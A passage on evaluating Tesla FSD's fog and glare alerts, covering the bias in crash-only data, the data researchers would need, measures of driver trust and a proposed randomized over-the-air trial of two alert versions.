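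Even complete crash reports would be misleading, because they leave out the times when a warning worked. Suppose FSD meets fog 10,000 times and warns the driver in 9,000 of them. Drivers fail to take over in 5% of the cases with a warning and 60% of those without one, and one such failure in 50 ends in a crash. That makes nine crashes after a warning and 12 without one. An investigator who saw only the crashes would find that most of these drivers had received no warning, although the system had warned 90% of the time.

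Researchers would therefore need a record of every stretch of poor visibility, whether or not the car detected it. They could have people label a sample of the recorded video, or they could match each car's position to weather station records, although those would not include glare or a dirty lens. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would allow researchers to calculate a crash rate per mile driven with FSD. It did not ask for mileage in fog or glare, so researchers will not be able to tell from the answer how much more dangerous those conditions are.

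For each stretch, the record should show when the alert came, where the driver was looking, and when she slowed the car or took over. It should also show what FSD would have done without her, because a needless takeover may look the same as one that prevented a crash. Engineers could estimate this by replaying the recorded drive in a simulator.

To measure trust separately, a researcher could occasionally ask drivers, after they had parked, how many of 100 similar drives in fog they would expect FSD to complete without help. Comparing their answers with the replay results would show whether they overtrust or undertrust the system. If the alert calibrates trust, drivers who receive it should give estimates closer to the replay results, both for fog and for clear weather.

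Tesla could test whether the alert makes a difference by sending two versions, a yellow alert with a chime and one without, to randomly chosen groups of cars. It already distributes software over the air. Suppose 70% of drivers look up and respond to the silent version within four seconds. An 80% chance of detecting a rise to 75% would require about 1,250 drivers in each group, counting one alert per driver. Tesla's fleet is easily large enough for that, whereas a trial that waited for differences in crashes might take years. Comparing drivers' responses before and after Tesla's 2024 change would be easier but would provide weaker evidence, because other software changes and the season could also have altered those responses.

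A road trial could also measure how drivers' behavior changes over time, which short simulator experiments could not. Researchers could compare a driver's response to her first alert with her response to her fiftieth to see whether she learns to ignore the alerts. They could also check whether she comes to watch the road less closely in fog when no alert appears.
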